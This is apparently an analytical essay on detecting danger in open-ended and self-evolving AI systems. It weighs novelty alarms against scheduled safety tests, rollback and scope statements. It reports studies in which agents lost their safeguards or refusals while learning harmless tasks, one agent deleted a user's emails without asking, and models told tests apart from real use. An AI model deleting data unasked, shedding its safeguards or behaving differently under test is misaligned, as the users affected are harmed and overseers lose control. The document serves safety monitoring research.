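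Measures with independent errors are hard to find. Change and novelty rose and fell together in Avida, so requiring both to rise would add little. A burst of useless mutations might raise both. Pairing a count of new code with a direct test of behaviour would probably work better, although the alarm would then miss any event that either measure could not detect.

An operator also needs evidence for the alarm's error rates. An alarm that caught all five events in a trial could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because ordinary checkpoints are plentiful, but an operator would still need about 3,000 of them without a false alarm to be confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

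Choosing an alarm's threshold on the same runs used to measure its error rates would make the alarm look more accurate than it is. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* warns that researchers can adjust their measurements and thresholds until they detect past tipping points accurately, yet still get false alarms and misses on future ones. The operator should therefore set the threshold on one group of runs and measure the error rates on another.

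## Whether novelty is a sign of danger, and what operators could do with a warning

A novelty alarm can show an operator that a run is still innovating, but not whether the run has left its intended scope. A run can still be innovating within that scope, or be outside it and no longer innovating.

Flow-Lenia's largest worlds produced new structures, but these were patches of simulated matter that could not affect anything outside the grid, so no amount of such novelty would endanger anyone. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case. The researchers had language models speed up programs that check permissions before they act. One shortcut was to store the answer to a permission check and reuse it. This was safe until the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw a permission without the program noticing. After changes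 of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions, although their code was the same as before and a novelty measure applied to them would have read zero.

None of the generic measures contains a term for harm. Activity statistics depend on how long components last, the MODES metrics depend on ancestry and fitness, and observer-based measures depend on distances or prediction errors. Fitness can't substitute for a measure of harm, because it means success by the run's own standard, and a parasite that harms its neighbours can be very fit.

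### Three levels of aims

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain how an open-ended search can depart from what its designer wanted. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including the unstated wish that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

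Biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, but people pursue food and sex. Hunger helped people survive and reproduce when food was scarce, but it now contributes to obesity.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, such as accuracy for a classifier. In an open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Novelty search, for instance, leaves out the experimenter's goal. Evolved programs have often scored well on their tests without doing what the designers intended. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds that a more effective search reaches such behaviour sooner, because improving the search does not correct a bad test.

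Ecoffet and colleagues do not regard every departure as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, exists because humans stopped merely maximising their reproduction. Creativity and control are in tension because restrictions tight enough to exclude every bad outcome may also exclude the discoveries that make the search worthwhile.

They offer few firm recommendations but propose experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy its state into several runs with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. Another is to look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a forbidden one, such as a robot hitting a wall. They also suggest moving POET's agents into a second simulator with altered physics, as a cheap substitute for testing in the real world. They want automatic ways to interpret evolved designs,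 which people might otherwise need years to understand.

Copying the run seems most useful to an operator. Several isolated copies, run ahead of the original, could give some idea of what it might do next, although each copy would need about as much computation as the original.

### From less predictable to less safe

Sheth and colleagues make a more formal argument, starting from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, in which a novel system keeps producing artifacts that are harder to predict. Let h(A) be the harm that artifact A does, and let M_t be what the observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is then

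R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and an artifact counts as acceptably safe if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Safety certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

For example, if the threshold is 0.1, the observer might estimate the risk at 0.05 for next week's tool and 0.3 for next year's, so approving the first would be no reason to approve the second.

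This is a real danger, but it does not follow from novelty. The novelty condition restricts prediction errors but does not restrict h. Suppose an observer of a picture-drawing system considers ten pictures equally likely tomorrow and a thousand equally likely next year. The probability of each picture falls from 0.1 to 0.001, but if all thousand are harmless, the risk stays at zero. Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty and learnability alone cannot establish a parallel formula for human values, and the same is true of their formula for risk.

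The formula also leaves out what is probably the worst case, an artifact whose estimated risk is low but whose actual risk is high. Both risks in the formula are estimates by the same observer at the same time, so it only describes dangers the observer can already foresee. Novelty does matter in the worst case, because an observer who predicts badly will probably judge risks badly too. Novelty is therefore a reason to trust old safety tests less, but it is much weaker evidence that harm is coming.

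Unpredictable details can also coexist with predictable patterns. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that people could use. Parasites are a good candidate. Nobody could have predicted their exact code in Tierra or Stringmol, but they appeared early in both, so anyone building another world of self-copying programs should expect them. Selective breeding is also encouraging, since it produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Ecological interventions are less encouraging. The cane toads that people released in Australia caused serious damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Regularities can help an operator decide what to test for, but they cannot rule out exceptions such as citrate use in *E. coli*.

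Sheth and colleagues also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI assistant. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. The example shows that safety work fell behind, but it doesn't show that this was unavoidable.

Another of their examples involves hardly any novelty. An OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails after the system compressed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask first. The agent could already delete email and had only lost a restriction on doing so.

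Their proposals do not depend on the formal argument. Cheap monitors could check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or more expensive reviewers. Safety tests could change as the system does. Designers could keep exploration close to behaviours known to be safe, or set a "complexity budget" that limits how much successive artifacts may differ. Such a budget would have the weaknesses of whatever measure it used, and removing a safeguard might use up almost none of it.

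### Agents that became less safe while learning harmless tasks

Experiments on self-modifying agents give a better idea of how harm arises in practice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested four ways for an agent to change: retraining its model, accumulating memories, making tools and reorganising its workflow. Safety declined in all four.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those lessons. With the lessons, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out harmfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 iterations to improve how a system solved coding problems. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow seemed harmless because it only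 made three attempts and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

The timing of the decline in safety also varied. When models trained on tasks they had made up, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

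Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked whether such effects might come only from longer prompts. Their agents stored experience from harmless tasks and later retrieved the most relevant items. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three safety benchmarks. In a follow-up with five models, they replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing requests that four of the models carried out.

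| Model | Before | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains very little of the increase. The agents had mostly become more willing to act and less willing to refuse. They did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful tasks helped, but they also made the agents refuse harmless ones.

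Newer models have similar problems. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired self-modifying agents with copies that could not change. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, largely because the researchers had searched for tests that the copies would pass and the self-modifying agents would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, which are a fairer comparison but still not a random sample of tasks, the self-modifying agents failed 32% and the copies 24%. In one failure, an agent wrote a tool that made hiding private details optional instead of the default.

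*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field, mainly for the risk of deliberate attacks. It divides such systems into five components and five stages of change, and rates 17 of the 25 combinations as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists. These ratings are judgements, but a case study supports the concern about persistence, since all 40 attacks tried on Hermes, a framework built around self-modification, left lasting changes.

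### Harm through loss

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) describe a kind of harm that novelty measures are especially likely to miss. They studied agents whose written instructions change while the model stays fixed. In one environment, the instructions included four overlapping safeguards against using other people's login details. An automatic process proposed deleting safeguards one at a time and kept each deletion that passed a test on a batch of tasks.

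Deleting a safeguard has almost no visible effect while another good one remains. In one run the process removed three of the four safeguards, and the rate of misuse rose only from 0% to 2.5%. A weaker model given the same instructions misused login details in 57.5% of runs.

Testing task performance more thoroughly could make the loss of a safeguard more likely. In a second environment, one safeguard made the agent fail some tasks, so deleting it improved performance. At one size of improvement, a statistical test on batches of 20 tasks was too insensitive to detect the difference, and all six runs kept the safeguard. With batches of 40 tasks, the test detected it, and all six runs lost the safeguard.

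The MODES metrics would not detect these deletions if fitness meant task success, because the knockout step would already have discarded any redundant safeguard. Losing it would not affect the measured change, novelty or complexity.

### Writing down the intended scope

An operator cannot tell whether a run has left its intended scope without having written the scope down. For a population of agents that maintain software, part of the document might look like this:

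| Subject | Intended scope | If the run goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Agents edit only their own project folder | Block access and examine the lineage |
| Network | Agents make no outside connections | Pause the run |
| Messages | The population sends at most 100 a day | Hold further messages and investigate |
| Deletion | Agents always ask a person first | Return to a version that still asks |

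The third row covers changes in quantity alone. The last row covers something agents must keep, which a list of forbidden capabilities would leave out. So and colleagues found that keeping safety instructions out of the search's reach preserved the overlapping safeguards. Testing the agent with each safeguard removed in turn was also effective.

Operators can then write a test for each row. Testing every new agent may be impractical, so in a sealed simulation they could reasonably test only those that pass a short persistence filter. If agents can act on the outside world, however, operators should test each new version before deploying it, because a harmful agent can do damage long before it passes the filter.

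Operators need separate results for each lineage, because *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that severe failures in self-evolving agents tend to concentrate in a few lineages while average performance improves. It also reports that validation during selection agreed with results on new episodes only about 56% of the time. Ren and colleagues likewise recommend tracking safety violations and lost abilities across iterations, as well as average success.

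Operators should also hold each version to the original's standards, not just its parent's. If each update is allowed to lower the refusal rate by 2% of its current value, 30 updates can cut the rate almost in half, even though no single drop looks serious. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of drift unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any step.

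### When to pause, and what to run instead

A failed test makes a difference only if it affects what the system runs next. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with archives built from parts of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. After a change in the permission rules, archives that ranked programs by their old scores kept selecting unsafe ones in 22 of 48 runs, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. Updating the scores eliminated the failures on the original tests, but separately written tests still exposed unsafe programs in three runs. Operators should therefore retest old lineages when the environment changes, even if the lineages have not changed.

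Rejecting bad proposals is also not enough, because the program already running may be unsafe. In 14 cases, that program and both proposed replacements failed their tests. Keeping the current program until a better one arrived left an unsafe program running in all 14, while going back to the original program restored safety in all of them. Going back works only if the original is still safe, so a complete rule would run an older version that passes the current tests and pause if there is none.

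Limiting what a run can reach is the only precaution that does not require anyone to recognise the problem first. Expected harm can never exceed the greatest possible harm, so if isolation keeps that maximum below ε, in the notation of Sheth and colleagues, every artifact is acceptably safe, however unpredictable it is. The true maximum is hard to know, because an evolved program may find a way out that the operator overlooked, and people may carry its output outside.

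Shao and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a checklist for deploying self-evolving agents. It includes isolated execution with hard limits on computing power and on network and file access, a permanent log of every self-modification, and a tested way to return to a safe version. It also requires people to review any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety rules. They call such measures necessary but not sufficient.

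### What developers' safety frameworks cover

AI developers already have similar rules, though for a somewhat different purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many of the frameworks use "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to adding specified safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, such as helping novices make biological weapons. Some include rules for pausing development. When the report appeared, OpenAI's framework required a halt to development at its "critical" level until safeguards met the matching standard, and Meta's also called for development to stop at its highest level.

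These commitments concern named capabilities, so they resemble a scope statement with added tests. The thresholds the report compares are levels of capability or risk, not rates of novelty. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks differ in how often they require evaluations. This matters a great deal for systems that keep changing. If a developer tests only when a new model appears, an agent that rewrites its own tools or instructions can change substantially between tests while the model stays the same.

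The report also states that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every failure, and it lists continuous monitoring as one available response. Evidence that these practices work is still limited. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even frequent tests can give false reassurance.

### Fixed schedules and tests guided by novelty

Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints and the operator can run only 20 full safety tests. Testing every fifth checkpoint would reveal a lasting problem within four checkpoints of its appearance, provided the tests can detect it. Testing only the 20 checkpoints with the highest novelty might catch a new capability immediately, but a lost safeguard might never trigger a test. If the operator spaced ten tests evenly and used novelty to choose when to run the other ten, a lasting problem would wait at most nine checkpoints for a scheduled test,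 and the operator could still react quickly to something new.

The experiments on self-modifying agents are a reason to put scheduled tests first, because much of the harm in them came from familiar abilities, lost restrictions or changed surroundings. Testing every ten rounds was enough to show that the customer-service agent collapsed between rounds 50 and 60. Operators should schedule tests by the number of updates or births rather than by days, and start early, since safety in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues fell most sharply near the beginning.

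Novelty measures are more useful for choosing which lineages deserve a closer look. A scheduled test can find only what somebody thought to test for, whereas a person or a capable model can examine an unfamiliar lineage without knowing what to expect. Anything worrying they find can be added to the scheduled tests. More direct monitors can also help. Das and colleagues built one that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of unresolved risk. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the agents had been changing their tools, it caught only about 55% of the harmful outputs, because the fault often lay in the tool rather than the reasoning.

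Nobody appears to have compared novelty-guided and scheduled testing on the same runs. An operator could start by examining some randomly chosen lineages alongside those with high novelty scores. If 6 of 50 high-scoring lineages and 5 of 50 random ones were outside the intended scope, the novelty scores would be adding little, and the operator would do better to run more scheduled tests.
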